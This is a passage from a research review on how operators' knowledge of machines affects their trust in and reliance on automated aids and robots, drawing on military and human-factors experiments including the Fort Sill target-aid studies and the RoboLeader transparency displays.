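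The instructions made no difference to how much people produced or how well they diagnosed unfamiliar failures. People who had learned procedures kept the plant steadier, but learning the principles had no apparent effect. People did learn from the instructions, since a written test at the end showed that the groups knew different things. Morris and Rouse (1985) published the same experiment as a journal article, *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving*.

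The result for unfamiliar failures weakens the case for teaching operators how machines work, because such knowledge should help most with those failures. Kieras and Bovair's condition offers a partial explanation, since a person could know how every quantity in a plant influences the others and still be unable to work out which valve to adjust next. But the fourth group had learned how the principles related to the procedures and did no better, so people may also need practice in using such knowledge under pressure.

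Rouse and Morris found a similar pattern across a wider literature. *On Looking into the Black Box* (1985) lists five process-control studies, including their own, in which teaching theory did not improve performance and sometimes made it worse. Foley's review of seven studies of electronics troubleshooting found that scores on theory tests did not correlate with job performance. In one of those seven, Williams and Whitmore found that people's knowledge of theory was at its best straight after training, when their troubleshooting was at its worst. Three years later the reverse was true, presumably because experience had taught them what the course had not. In mathematics, students who had learned general principles were better at answering questions about the subject, but worse at solving problems, than students who had learned methods of calculation.

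Rouse and Morris think that courses presented the theory in the wrong form, or with too little guidance on how to use it. They do not conclude that the theory was irrelevant. Kieras gives a more specific reason for electronics. Technicians often repair complex equipment by replacing the defective module, which they find by tracing power or signals from one module to the next. A plan of what is connected to what helps them do this, while Ohm's law and the physics of transistors do not. Such a plan is the same sort of knowledge that helped people with the phaser panel.

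Teaching procedures alone has drawbacks too. Jonassen and Hung (2006), in *Learning to Troubleshoot*, write that neither theory nor specific procedures, taught in the traditional way, have given learners troubleshooting skills that transfer. Hockey, Sauer and Wastell (2007), in *Adaptability of Training in Simulated Process Control*, found more support for mechanical understanding than Morris did. They gave two groups six hours of training on a simulated cabin air system, emphasising knowledge of the system for one group and use of procedures for the other. Both groups then ran the simulation for three hours, with loud noise during the middle hour.

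The group trained on the system did better at the main control task, especially when faults were unfamiliar or complex. The group trained on procedures did better at lower-priority tasks, and noise disturbed them less. So mechanical understanding can help in the cases where Morris found no effect, at least after hours of training. But reasoning about how the system works appears to use attention that an operator may need for other tasks. This matters for a soldier who has to supervise a robot while listening to a radio and watching a treeline.

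### When the machine changes by itself

Unlike the phaser panel, which did nothing until somebody touched it, an autonomous system acts by itself, so to predict its next action an operator has to know its current state as well as its workings. The human-factors researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods showed in the 1990s that this can be hard even for professionals. In one experiment, airline pilots flew a simulated trip that included events chosen to test their understanding of the flight management system, the computer that guides an airliner along its route.

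The pilots could make the system work in standard situations, but unusual, time-critical events exposed gaps in their knowledge of how its modes work and interact. A mode is a setting that determines the automation's current task, and the automation can sometimes switch modes without a command from the pilot. Pilots also lost track of which mode was active. The result is called an automation surprise, in which the aircraft does something its crew did not expect.

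Some of these surprises came from poor mechanical understanding, so better teaching might have prevented them. Others would surprise even a pilot who knew the system perfectly. If she believes the autopilot is holding an angle of descent when it is holding a rate of descent, she will make the wrong prediction even if she reasons correctly. The diagram group had an easier time because their panel had few internal states and lights showed most of them. The secondary accumulator had no light, so they had to press the button to find out its state.

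### Believing that one understands

An operator may also think she knows how a machine works when she doesn't. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated their understanding of how 48 things work, such as a zip and a can opener. Next they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of these work. They then answered a question that only someone who understood the mechanism could get right, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

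People rated their understanding of the devices lower after trying to explain them. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. An operator is therefore probably a better judge of whether she knows how to operate a robot than of whether she knows how it works.

Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes lay people's understanding of mechanisms as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent. Kieras found much the same when he asked students to describe everyday electronics from memory. They agreed closely about what a device was for and how to operate it, but gave only sketchy accounts of its insides, especially for a complicated device like a television.

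One possible cause of the illusion is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its mechanism works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. A person who can give those instructions may believe that she has explained the mechanism. Ready access to information may add to the effect because, according to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may feel that they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

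The illusion seems to be partly a general overconfidence in one's understanding. Meyers (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one thing also exposes people's overconfidence about unrelated things. If that holds for military equipment, asking a soldier to explain how her radio works might also make her less overconfident about her understanding of her robot.

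Experts are subject to the illusion too, and real expertise can lead to a related mistake. *How Experts and Nonexperts Operate Electronic Equipment from Instructions* (Kieras, Tibbits and Bovair, 1984) compared how 21 people experienced in electronics, many of them former military technicians, and 19 students operated six devices. The experts were about a third faster overall. Some participants were allowed to skip instructions, which helped the experts on every device except a laboratory stimulator that almost nobody had used before. On that device, experts often skipped the instructions and made mistakes. One had sound general knowledge but did not know how that particular machine was wired. He plugged an indicator light into the wrong socket and then spent a long time adjusting the controls to make it come on.

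This affects how to read the military interviews and surveys in which people say that understanding a system makes them trust it. Some of them may only feel that they understand it. To learn whether actual understanding helps, an experimenter has to test for it, as Kieras and Bovair did with their quiz. Even with such a simple diagram, many participants at first misunderstood what the booster and main accumulator lights meant, and the four-step shortcut depends on reading one of those lights correctly.

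### Systems and tasks that meet the condition

Kieras says his findings fit systems in which something such as energy or information travels from one point to the next through separate parts, each of which either works or doesn't. He wrote a computer program of about 50 rules that operated the phaser panel by tracing a path for the power through the diagram and then setting the controls to open that path. When the device failed to respond, the program looked for the break and tried to plan another route. The program also accounted for a reasonable part of the variation in how long people paused between actions, which suggests that people were doing something similar.

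Parts of many military systems are like this, including power supplies, radio links, sensor feeds and the interlocks that stop a weapon from firing. For example, the operator of the tracked robot that drives ahead of a patrol and labels vehicles might find that the distance reading has vanished from her tablet while the camera picture is still clear. If she knows that the recognition aid needs the laser to work out a vehicle's size, she can infer that the camera and radio link are working, that the laser or its connection has failed, and that she should stop accepting labels that depend on size. She can work this out without knowing optics or having been taught a procedure for it.

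Knowing how the aid works only partly helps the operator predict what it will do in dust, because she can tell which way it will err but not how often. Such knowledge helps her even less to predict how the robot will steer around obstacles. When software weighs slope, distance and roughness against one another, she has no single chain of cause and effect to trace. With a neural network, even a complete list of the parts does not let anyone infer the output.

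How much mechanical understanding helps depends as much on the task as on the machine. It adds little when an operator is carrying out a drill she has practised until it is automatic. It is most useful when something has failed in a way that no drill covers, the display shows enough of the system's state to reason from, and she has time to reason. A fault in a robot that has stopped on an empty road may meet all three conditions. An air defence operator with seconds to accept or reject a target has much less chance to use what she knows, even if she could trace how the system works.

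## Do people who know more about a system trust it more?

People who know how a device works can sometimes predict it better, if they have the time and information to reason it through. The argument for teaching operators about their machines also assumes that operators who can predict a machine will trust it, and that operators who trust it will use it properly. Researchers have tested whether knowledge raises trust by giving people facts about a system in advance and then asking how much they trust it, or by comparing people who already know different amounts. They have tested whether trust leads to use by comparing people's trust scores with what they did with the machine. Explanations displayed during a task are a separate matter, because operators have to read them while they work.

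### A reason for the aid's mistakes

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports the experiments most directly relevant to soldiers and target recognition. In three studies, students at Cameron University looked for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma, with help from an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes.

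Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) describe earlier versions of the task in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory. Each participant saw about 200 slides, each for roughly three quarters of a second. About half the slides contained one soldier, who was sometimes easy to spot and sometimes well hidden. The experimenters told participants that a computer routine scanned each photograph for contrasts that suggested a human being. The screen showed the word "present" and a red circle if the routine found such a contrast, and "absent" and a green circle if it didn't. Participants had unlimited time to give their own answers, and missing a soldier counted as seriously as reporting one who wasn't there.

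In the 2003 studies, participants initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even if it was reliable, unless the experimenters explained why it might make mistakes. Participants who received this explanation trusted the aid more and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

An aid that looks for contrasts might make mistakes because a shadow can produce the same sort of contrast as a person. Knowing this is a small piece of mechanical understanding, because it connects what the software does with a particular kind of mistake. The experiments are therefore good evidence that mechanical understanding can raise trust. They are also evidence against the more careful claim that it calibrates trust, since the explanation reassured people about the aids whether or not that trust was warranted.

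At least two things could account for this. People often expect automation to be nearly perfect, so when an aid overlooks a soldier in plain view, they may conclude that it is broken. Knowing why the aid made the mistake may let them see it as an ordinary limitation instead. Alternatively, participants may have taken the explanation as a sign that the designers knew about the aid's faults and had them under control, in which case a vague or even false explanation might have worked just as well. An experimenter could test between these possibilities by giving some people a real reason and telling others only that engineers had studied the aid's errors.

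The participants were students looking at slides, and a wrong answer put nobody in danger, so soldiers might be harder to reassure. But people in any setting can easily make the students' mistake of treating a good reason for an error as evidence that errors are rare.

### Why a reason is different from an error rate

Suppose there are two aids, and both sometimes mistake shadows for soldiers. Half the slides have strong shadows. A participant working without either aid gets 75% of slides right, whether or not there are shadows. (These figures are invented.)

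| | Aid A | Aid B | Participant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on slides without strong shadows | 98% | 68% | 75% |
| Correct on slides with strong shadows | 82% | 52% | 75% |
| Correct overall | 90% | 60% | 75% |

Shadows lower the accuracy of both aids by 16 percentage points, and the explanation "it confuses shadows with people" is equally true of both. Yet the participant should accept all of Aid A's answers, even in shadow, and ignore all of Aid B's, even in good light. If she knows only why her aid makes mistakes, she can't tell which one she has. If the explanation persuades her to accept Aid B's answers, her score falls from 75% to 60%.

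Knowing why an aid fails becomes useful when the aid is better than its user in some conditions and worse in others, like the patrol robot's aid in clear air and dust. But the user also has to know roughly how accurate the aid is and notice the shadows. The students at Cameron University saw each slide for less than a second, which left little time to check for anything except a soldier.

Knowing one reason a system makes mistakes can also make people too quick to excuse them. An operator who has learned that shadows can cause errors may wrongly blame shadows when the aid misses a soldier in an evenly lit field. She would do better to treat that miss as a sign of a second fault she hasn't been told about.

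In the earlier experiments at Cameron University, giving students accurate behavioural knowledge in the form of error counts was not enough to make most of them rely on the aid. The students judged each slide before they saw the aid's answer, and after all 200 slides the experimenters told some of them how many mistakes they and the aid had made. The students then chose whether their own decisions or the aid's would earn them cafeteria coupons, worth 50 cents for each correct answer on ten randomly chosen slides. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, 81% of those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were still chose their own decisions. When students in one of these experiments had to justify their choice, 23% wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves.

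### Marines who thought they had trained a robot

A Marine Corps experiment gave participants much more contact with a machine than a slide show and a sentence of explanation would provide. *This Is My Robot* (Yurkovich, 2020), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, tested whether infantry Marines would trust a small ground robot more if they believed they had trained it themselves. Forty Marines took part at Camp Lejeune in North Carolina, all men ranked from lance corporal to sergeant.

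Each Marine first played a video game in which he drove a model of the robot through five lessons, such as moving along hallways, entering rooms and crossing courtyards. The control group learned the robot's capabilities and limitations from the game. The other group played almost the same game, but the experimenters told them the robot was learning from their driving. A picture of a neural network in the corner of their screen changed after each repetition.

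Each Marine then chose whether to operate the real robot by remote control or in autonomous mode. If he chose remote control, the experimenters pretended that the controller would not connect and asked him to use autonomous mode instead. The robot searched a courtyard and a building while the Marine counted red squares on another screen to simulate a squad leader's other duties. Eye-tracking glasses recorded how often he looked at the robot's camera feed. Afterwards he filled in the Jian trust scale.

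A hidden operator actually drove the robot, which had no autonomy and had learned nothing. For Marines who thought they had trained the robot, he copied some of their choices from the game, such as whether to cross the courtyard quickly or slowly and whether to look into a room before entering. For the control group, he drove it the same way every time.

Believing they had trained the robot made no clear difference to the Marines' trust. Those who believed this had an average trust score of 4.79 out of 7, compared with 4.96 in the control group, and both groups looked at the robot's picture about 37 times. Twelve of the 19 Marines who thought they had trained the robot chose autonomous mode, compared with nine of the 21 in the control group, but in groups this small that difference could easily be chance.

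The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Yurkovich had planned for 50 participants, enough to detect only a fairly large difference, and then lost two days to snow and the unit's training schedule. Given the trust scores, thinking they had trained the robot could have raised the Marines' trust by up to about a third of a point or lowered it by up to about two thirds of a point.

The result also does not show that knowledge has no effect on trust. Both groups practised with the robot's controls and movements, and both played the game, so the experiment could not show whether the game itself changed anyone's trust. Neither group learned how the supposed software turned a camera picture into a movement. The groups differed mainly in where they believed the robot's behaviour had come from. The control group also had a reason for confidence, because the experimenters described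 their robot's autonomous mode as "the best in the Silicon Valley industry". A Marine might reasonably prefer that robot to one that had copied him for about 20 minutes.

The Marines who thought they were teaching the robot took the job seriously, spending an average of 1,150 seconds on the game, about four minutes longer than the control group. This may be the most useful finding in the thesis for an instructor who wants soldiers to practise more, but enthusiasm for a training course does not show that the course has built trust.

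### Telling drivers about faults in advance

The Fort Sill participants lost trust in an aid when they saw it fail. Psychologists at Ulm University in Germany tested whether people would lose less trust if they learned about a system's faults before encountering one. They used a driving simulator with a car that could steer, brake and overtake by itself on a motorway, and asked participants to rate their trust repeatedly during the drive.

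In the psychologists' first study, all 31 people experienced one malfunction during practice, but nobody told them its cause. In the main drive, trust rose gradually as long as the car drove without trouble. For one group, the car malfunctioned again halfway through, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. This group's trust dropped from 5.69 to 5.06 on a seven-point scale, then returned to 5.74 after more trouble-free driving. By the end, they trusted the car about as much as the group that had no malfunction in the main drive. People also trusted the car a little less for a while after it asked them to take the wheel because it had reached the limits of what it was designed to handle.

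In the second study, with 47 people, the experimenters told some participants that large reflecting surfaces, such as the white side of a lorry, could confuse the car's sensors. These participants also heard how the car would bring itself to a stop, and they experienced a malfunction during practice. The others heard only that the car would enter a safe mode if something went wrong.

The detailed information did not noticeably lower trust before the main drive. Average trust was 5.19 among people who had received it and 5.33 among people who had not, a difference well within the range of chance. When the car malfunctioned during the drive, trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 in the group with little information, but only from 5.75 to 5.67 in the group that knew what to expect.

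The evidence for this benefit is thin. Only 11 people in the less informed group and 12 in the better informed group experienced the malfunction. The psychologists tested each group separately for a dip in trust and found one only in the less informed group, which is weaker evidence than showing that one dip was larger than the other. Because the better informed group was given a cause, a description of the safe stop and some practice, it is also hard to tell how much knowing about the sensors helped. Participants in the first study had practised the stop without hearing a cause, and their trust still fell when the car malfunctioned in the main drive, so practice alone was probably not enough. Either the cause or the description of the safe stop could have made the difference.

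It is also unclear whether trust should have stayed steady. If the driver cared mainly about safety, the malfunction was reassuring, since the car detected its own problem and stopped without an accident. If she was in a hurry, it was a good reason to trust the car less. The questionnaire did not separate trust in the car's safety from trust that it would complete the trip. The psychologists argued that advance information helps people calibrate their trust, which is plausible, but their results show only that it may make trust steadier. Steady trust can still be poorly calibrated, as when an operator keeps trusting a bad system through repeated failures.

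Both sets of experiments indicate that telling people about a fault need not destroy their trust in the machine. A manufacturer or commander who hides a system's weaknesses for fear that soldiers will refuse to use it may be misjudging the risk. The Fort Sill results suggest that the greater danger is that soldiers will hear about a weakness, find the explanation sensible, and use the system too much.

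### Comparing people who already know different amounts

Most people who know something about AI learned it outside experiments, so researchers have also asked whether people with more knowledge or experience of AI are more willing to rely on it.

The largest study in a security setting is an experiment that Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, reported in 2024. They had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People with a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the strongest background in AI. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

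If the curve reflects an effect of knowledge, a two-hour introduction to AI might make a soldier who knows nothing about it more likely to accept a wrong answer. The curve also means that a survey's results depend on whom it includes. A survey of beginners might find that reliance rises with experience, while one that compared moderately experienced people with experts might not.

In consumer research, by contrast, Tully, Longoni and Appel reported in 2025 that people who knew less about AI were typically more receptive to using it. Most people the researchers asked had predicted the opposite. The explanation was that less knowledgeable people were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities, such as writing a poem, not that they thought more highly of its abilities. The link weakened or reversed for tasks that don't seem to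 require such qualities.

Receptivity is different from trust. Someone can enjoy using a program that writes poems without believing anything it writes. But the finding suggests that mechanical understanding could make people less keen on a machine, even if they learn nothing bad about it, because the machine no longer seems magical. It is doubtful that this would happen with a robot that labels vehicles, because people are unlikely to be in awe of that task for long.

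Attitudes also depend on what the machine is for. In an earlier study of American adults, Horowitz, Kahn and two colleagues found that people with more familiarity and expertise were more likely to support several autonomous technologies, including self-driving cars, but not autonomous weapons. People who know more about AI may be more confident that an autonomous weapon will hit its target and also have stronger views about whether a machine should aim weapons.

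None of these comparisons can show that knowledge causes trust. If a survey found that soldiers who know more about ground robots trust them more, learning about the robots may have raised their trust. But soldiers who already liked robots might have volunteered to work with them and learned about them there, while those who had had a bad experience stayed away. Or the knowledgeable soldiers might belong to units with newer equipment and trust their robots more because the robots are better. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as age or rank, but not for ones they haven't thought of. Horowitz and Kahn could decide which adviser a participant saw and how competent that adviser sounded, but they could not assign participants different amounts of experience with AI.

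Knowledge is also hard to measure with surveys. People who say they understand AI may be reporting their confidence, and people often believe they understand a mechanism until they have to explain it. General knowledge of AI may also have little to do with knowledge of a particular system. For example, someone who knows how a chatbot works may not know why a target-recognition aid needs a laser.

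Knowledge of the task can also complicate matters, because a person who is good at a job needs less help with it. *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, which has a co-author from the US Army Research Laboratory, describes an experiment that measured both the actual expertise of 529 people and their self-reported familiarity with the task. It measured both because less skilled people sometimes think they are better than others. If so, the people who most need a machine's advice may be the least likely to take it. An expert tank spotter and an overconfident beginner might both ignore the recognition aid, but only the beginner would be making a mistake. If researchers simply asked them how well they knew tanks, they might put both in the same group.

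### Whether people use what they trust

Even if knowledge raised trust, the armed forces would gain little unless trust changed what operators did. Lee and See concluded from earlier experiments that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they don't. They added that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it.

In a recent study of Army aviators, trust scores did not predict reliance on automation. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) describes an experiment at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory with 17 aviators, who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours. Each aviator did four computer tasks at once: monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any task to automation at any time, and a prompt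 suggested doing so if their performance slipped. There were four trials of about five minutes each, two with automation that was 90% accurate and two with automation that was 70% accurate.

The aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation before they started, and the Jian trust scale after every trial. Those who tended to trust automation in general also rated this automation as more trustworthy. But neither questionnaire predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they switched it on without a prompt, or whether they accepted the prompts. How often the aviators said they used automation predicted neither their trust nor their behaviour.

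Aviators' use of the automation depended much more on what they were doing at the time. They switched it on without a prompt in 59 of 68 trials for managing resources and 51 of 68 for tracking the target, but in only 25 for communications and 24 for monitoring systems. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high. This seems sensible, since someone handling four tasks at once will hand over the ones that need constant attention, whatever they think of the machine.

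The experiment is too limited to support a conclusion of "no relationship." With 17 people, it could have missed a moderate effect. The aviators also gave only one trust score per trial for automation that covered four very different tasks. An aviator who trusted it completely with resources and not at all with communications would have given it a middling score, which would be a poor guide to how he used it for either. A questionnaire for each task might have predicted use better.

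The aviators also used the automation about as much when it was 70% accurate as when it was 90% accurate. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels may have seemed good enough, and they could be right. Equal use is not necessarily poor calibration, because an aviator who would have done worse than 70% by hand while managing three other tasks was right to rely on the automation in every trial. Using it more did improve performance, but it did not make the work feel easier, perhaps because the aviators kept checking on it.

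Other experiments have found similar gaps between trust and use. Dzindolet and colleagues describe one by Lee and Moray, in which people ran a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of its three subsystems by hand or leave it to automation, and one subsystem failed from time to time. Most people rarely changed how they ran the plant after a failure. Some preferred manual control and others preferred automation, and they usually kept to their choice for the rest of the session.

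Whether people see an aid's answer before or after giving their own can also change how much they rely on it. When participants in the earlier Fort Sill experiments saw the aid's answer first, they were more likely to go wrong by following it than by ignoring it. They made errors on 27% of the slides that the aid had got wrong, compared with 13% of those it had got right. The students who later rejected the better aid had seen its answers only after giving their own. These were separate experiments that measured reliance in different ways, so the comparison is inexact. Still, differences in how well the two groups understood the aid seem unlikely to explain why one relied on it too much and the other too little, because the experimenters told both groups much the same about it.

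People may even choose one machine and express more trust in another. Yurkovich describes an experiment by Robert Gutzwiller and John Reeder in which participants compared search plans for an autonomous vehicle. Some plans came from software that a person had helped train, and others from software that had learned by itself. Participants more often chose the human-assisted plans as the ones that would best cover the area, but gave them lower trust scores. They may have trusted these plans less because somebody else had helped train the software. For this reason, Yurkovich had his Marines rate a robot that they believed they had trained themselves.

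Paul Lushenko, an Army officer at the US Army War College, surveyed officers at two American war colleges and reported in 2023 that they could support the use of AI-enabled weapons without trusting them. An officer may distrust such a weapon but still expect to need it because an adversary will have one.

Because reported trust and behavior can differ, a training officer could run a course that raises trust scores without changing what operators do. A course could also teach operators to switch the machine off in the right conditions without changing how much they say they trust it. That course would look like a failure if it were evaluated only with a trust questionnaire.

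### What people learn matters more than how much

Knowing more about a system can raise or lower people's trust in it, depending on what they learn. The students at Cameron University trusted the aid less after watching it make mistakes, but more after learning why it might make them. The Marines' belief that they had trained their robot had no detectable effect on their trust.

Whether knowledge raises or lowers trust probably also depends on what a person expected beforehand, though these experiments did not test this directly. A soldier might learn that her recognition aid labels 60% of vehicles correctly in dust. That figure should lower her trust if she had assumed the aid was nearly perfect, but it might raise her trust if she had just watched the aid mislabel three tractors in a row and decided it was useless. Her trust would match the aid's accuracy better in both cases, but a researcher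 who averaged the two changes could find no effect on trust.

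## Does showing the machine's reasoning during a mission help?

A transparency display shows an operator information about a robot while she is using it, so she has to remember less from the classroom when the robot does something odd. But it also gives her more to read, perhaps when she should be watching the road. Much of the military research on these displays comes from the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida and follows a model that Chen, Procci and colleagues set out in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014).

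### Three levels of information

The model is based partly on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around her. In this theory, people perceive the things in a situation, understand what they mean and project what will happen next. The model supports each of these with a level of display. Level 1 shows the machine's current status, goals and plans, level 2 adds its reasoning, and level 3 adds the outcomes it projects and how uncertain they are.

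Here is an invented screen for a robot truck that leads a supply convoy. Each level shows the text of the levels above it and adds its own.

| Level | Question it answers | Text added to the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Status and goals | What is the truck trying to do? | At checkpoint 4, heading for the depot. Plan: leave the main road and take the river road. |
| 2. Reasoning | Why? | Bomb reported on the main road, 2 km ahead. River road wide enough for all vehicles. |
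| 3. Projected outcomes | What should happen? | Arrival at 14:20, 15 minutes late, with 35% of fuel left. Strength of the bridge uncertain. |

Suppose the operator has just heard over the radio that engineers have removed the bomb. She can see from the level 2 screen that the truck no longer has a reason to turn off. If she had only the level 1 screen, she would have to guess whether the truck was avoiding the bomb or something she didn't know about.

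The level 2 screen explains a single decision. It doesn't show her how the software weighs a reported bomb against a weak bridge, so she gains little mechanical understanding from it. She also has to assume that the displayed reason is the one that produced the plan, which is harder to guarantee when the software learned its behaviour from data.

### Watching a robot

The simplest way to test a display is to have people watch a robot and then ask how much they trust it. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, had 45 students monitor a simulated ground robot moving across a map with a squad of soldiers. Fifteen students saw only the robot's current status, with green, yellow and red icons for its battery, sensors, mechanical condition and communications. Another 15 also saw coloured zones where shelling, jamming or rough ground might hinder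 the robot, or where conditions were favourable. The remaining 15 saw all of this plus the expected state of the robot's resources at the end of the route and which zones were uncertain.

The researchers expected trust to rise with each addition. They measured it before and after the task with a version of the Jian scale that runs from 11 to 77. Average trust rose from 57.2 to 60.7 among students who saw the status icons and zones. It fell slightly in the other two groups, from 54.6 to 52.7 with status alone and from 61.5 to 60.1 with the full display.

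These numbers are weak evidence that the zones built trust. Trust changed differently across the groups, by slightly more than chance would usually produce, but no two groups differed reliably, and a second trust questionnaire showed no such pattern. The students with the full display had started with the highest trust, and they finished less than a point below the students who saw the zones without predictions. Boyce and colleagues say the experiment had so few people that it is best treated as a pilot.

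The students' answers about which parts of the screen they found useful may matter more to a designer. Eleven of the 15 who saw the zones without predictions named the zones. Among those with the full display, only three named the zones, 12 named the basic status icons, and nobody named the predicted icons. Adding predictions may have led people to ignore the zones as well.

The students had no decision to make about the robot, so the experiment could not show whether a display helps people rely on a machine at the right times. Testing that requires a machine that is sometimes wrong and people who can overrule it.

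### Rejecting a bad route

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) met both conditions. In each of two experiments, 60 people supervised a simulated convoy of their own crewed vehicle, a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle. A program called RoboLeader recommended 18 route changes over three half-hour missions, and six of those recommendations were wrong. Participants also received messages from a commander that confirmed or ruled out the threats marked on their map, so they could work out the right answer every time without RoboLeader. But they also had to look for hostile people in the camera images and answer the commander's questions.

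A third of the participants saw only the recommendation. Another third also saw a reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. For the rest, the message included the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one, four or six hours. (The age of a report is not a projected outcome, so this display does not correspond to level 3 of the Army's model.)

In the first experiment, people who saw only the recommendation accepted an average of 3.25 of the six wrong routes. Those who also saw a reason accepted 1.14, and those who saw the reason and the report's age accepted 2.65. In the second experiment, the map also showed possible threats on the alternative route, and RoboLeader gave longer reasons that listed the threats on both routes and how much weight each one had. The corresponding averages were 1.00, 0.90 and 1.50, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

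The table converts the group averages into percentages and adds the trust scores, which could range from 12 to 84.

| Experiment | Display | Right routes accepted | Wrong routes accepted | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Recommendation only | 93% | 54% | 58.6 |
| First | With reason | 91% | 19% | 54.4 |
| First | With reason and report's age | 94% | 44% | 61.6 |
| Second | Recommendation only | 69% | 17% | 51.0 |
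| Second | With reason | 68% | 15% | 51.8 |
| Second | With reason and report's age | 74% | 25% | 52.0 |

In the first experiment, showing the reason greatly reduced overreliance, and people still accepted nearly all of the good routes, so their reliance was better calibrated. A likely explanation is that participants knew from the reason what to check. If RoboLeader's message mentioned a bomb and the commander had just ruled the bomb out, participants knew to reject the new route.

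Yet the people who chose best, those who saw the reason alone, also had the lowest average trust. Their trust was reliably lower than that of people who also saw the report's age, but not reliably lower than that of people who saw no reason. RoboLeader was right two thirds of the time with every display, so its accuracy does not explain the differences in trust. An army that picked the display with the highest trust score would have chosen the one with the report's age, and its operators would have accepted more than twice as many wrong routes as with the reason alone.

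It is less clear why adding the report's age did harm. Wright and colleagues suggest that it made the message ambiguous and that people responded by deferring to the software. For example, people can't tell from the age alone whether a bomb reported four hours ago is still there. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not measure how ambiguous people found the messages. A display that explained how quickly each kind of report becomes outdated might have helped.

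The second experiment complicates the case for showing reasons. Participants had more information about both routes, and even those who saw only the recommendation rejected most of the wrong recommendations. But all three groups also rejected between a quarter and a third of the good ones, compared with less than a tenth in the first experiment. They averaged 13.2 to 13.4 correct choices out of 18, only slightly better than the 12 they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. The best group in the first experiment averaged 15.7. With the extra information, participants showed less overreliance and more underreliance, and their decisions were slightly worse overall.

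Different people took part in the two experiments, so comparisons between the experiments are less reliable than comparisons between displays. The instructions may also have affected the results, because in the first experiment the researchers told participants that the alternative route was at least as safe as the original. Participants therefore had little reason to refuse a detour unless they received a message that the danger had passed.

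Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, obtained a more favourable result. Participants gave orders to several kinds of unmanned vehicle, with help from software that recommended a best plan and a backup for each mission. Everyone completed eight missions with each of three levels of display. The software was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

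Performance and trust both rose as the display showed more. Showing the reasoning could plausibly help with this kind of error, since operators who see what the software considered can notice what it left out. The rise in trust is harder to interpret, because the software was wrong equally often at every level, so greater accuracy can't explain it. People may have felt, with some justification, that they could now catch its mistakes. If so, the questionnaire partly measured trust in the software and the display together.

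### After a robot makes a mistake

If showing a robot's reasoning could protect trust after a mistake, it might help people forgive an occasional failure, but it might also lead them to overlook a serious fault. Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020), in *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, had people watch simulated squads of soldiers, each with a small robot, move through a training course. The researchers varied whether the robot made mistakes and how much of its reasoning people could see.

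According to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), the soldiers always responded correctly to events on the course, but the robot sometimes misunderstood those events. Participants always saw what the robot was doing, a basic reason for it and the expected result. In some trials they also saw the logic behind its decisions. The experiment therefore compared more explanation with less and did not test the effect of giving none.

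Mistakes lowered trust whether or not people saw the robot's reasoning. After an error, people rated the robot as less reliable, even if it made no more errors. Those ratings recovered slowly, but people remained less confident in their own judgement of the robot for the rest of the trials. Seeing the reasoning raised trust when the robot was collecting or filtering information, but not during other kinds of task.

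The students who looked for camouflaged soldiers in the Fort Sill slides reacted differently. They trusted an unreliable aid more after learning why it might make mistakes, possibly because the explanation described a general weakness that made the errors seem normal. People watching the squad saw the robot's reasoning for a particular choice and could compare that choice with what the soldiers did. When the robot was wrong, the display may have confirmed that it had misread the situation.

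Well-calibrated trust often has to fall after an error. The slow recovery might be excessive, but testing that would require comparing people's estimates of the robot's reliability with how often it was right. Reassuringly, the extra explanation at least did not stop people from noticing the mistakes.

### The cost of reading

None of the experiments found that showing more information made the work feel harder, although the obvious objection to these displays is that a busy operator has no attention to spare for them. In Boyce and colleagues' study, average workload was 38.1 out of 100 with status icons alone, 37.2 with zones and 41.4 with the full display, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time either.

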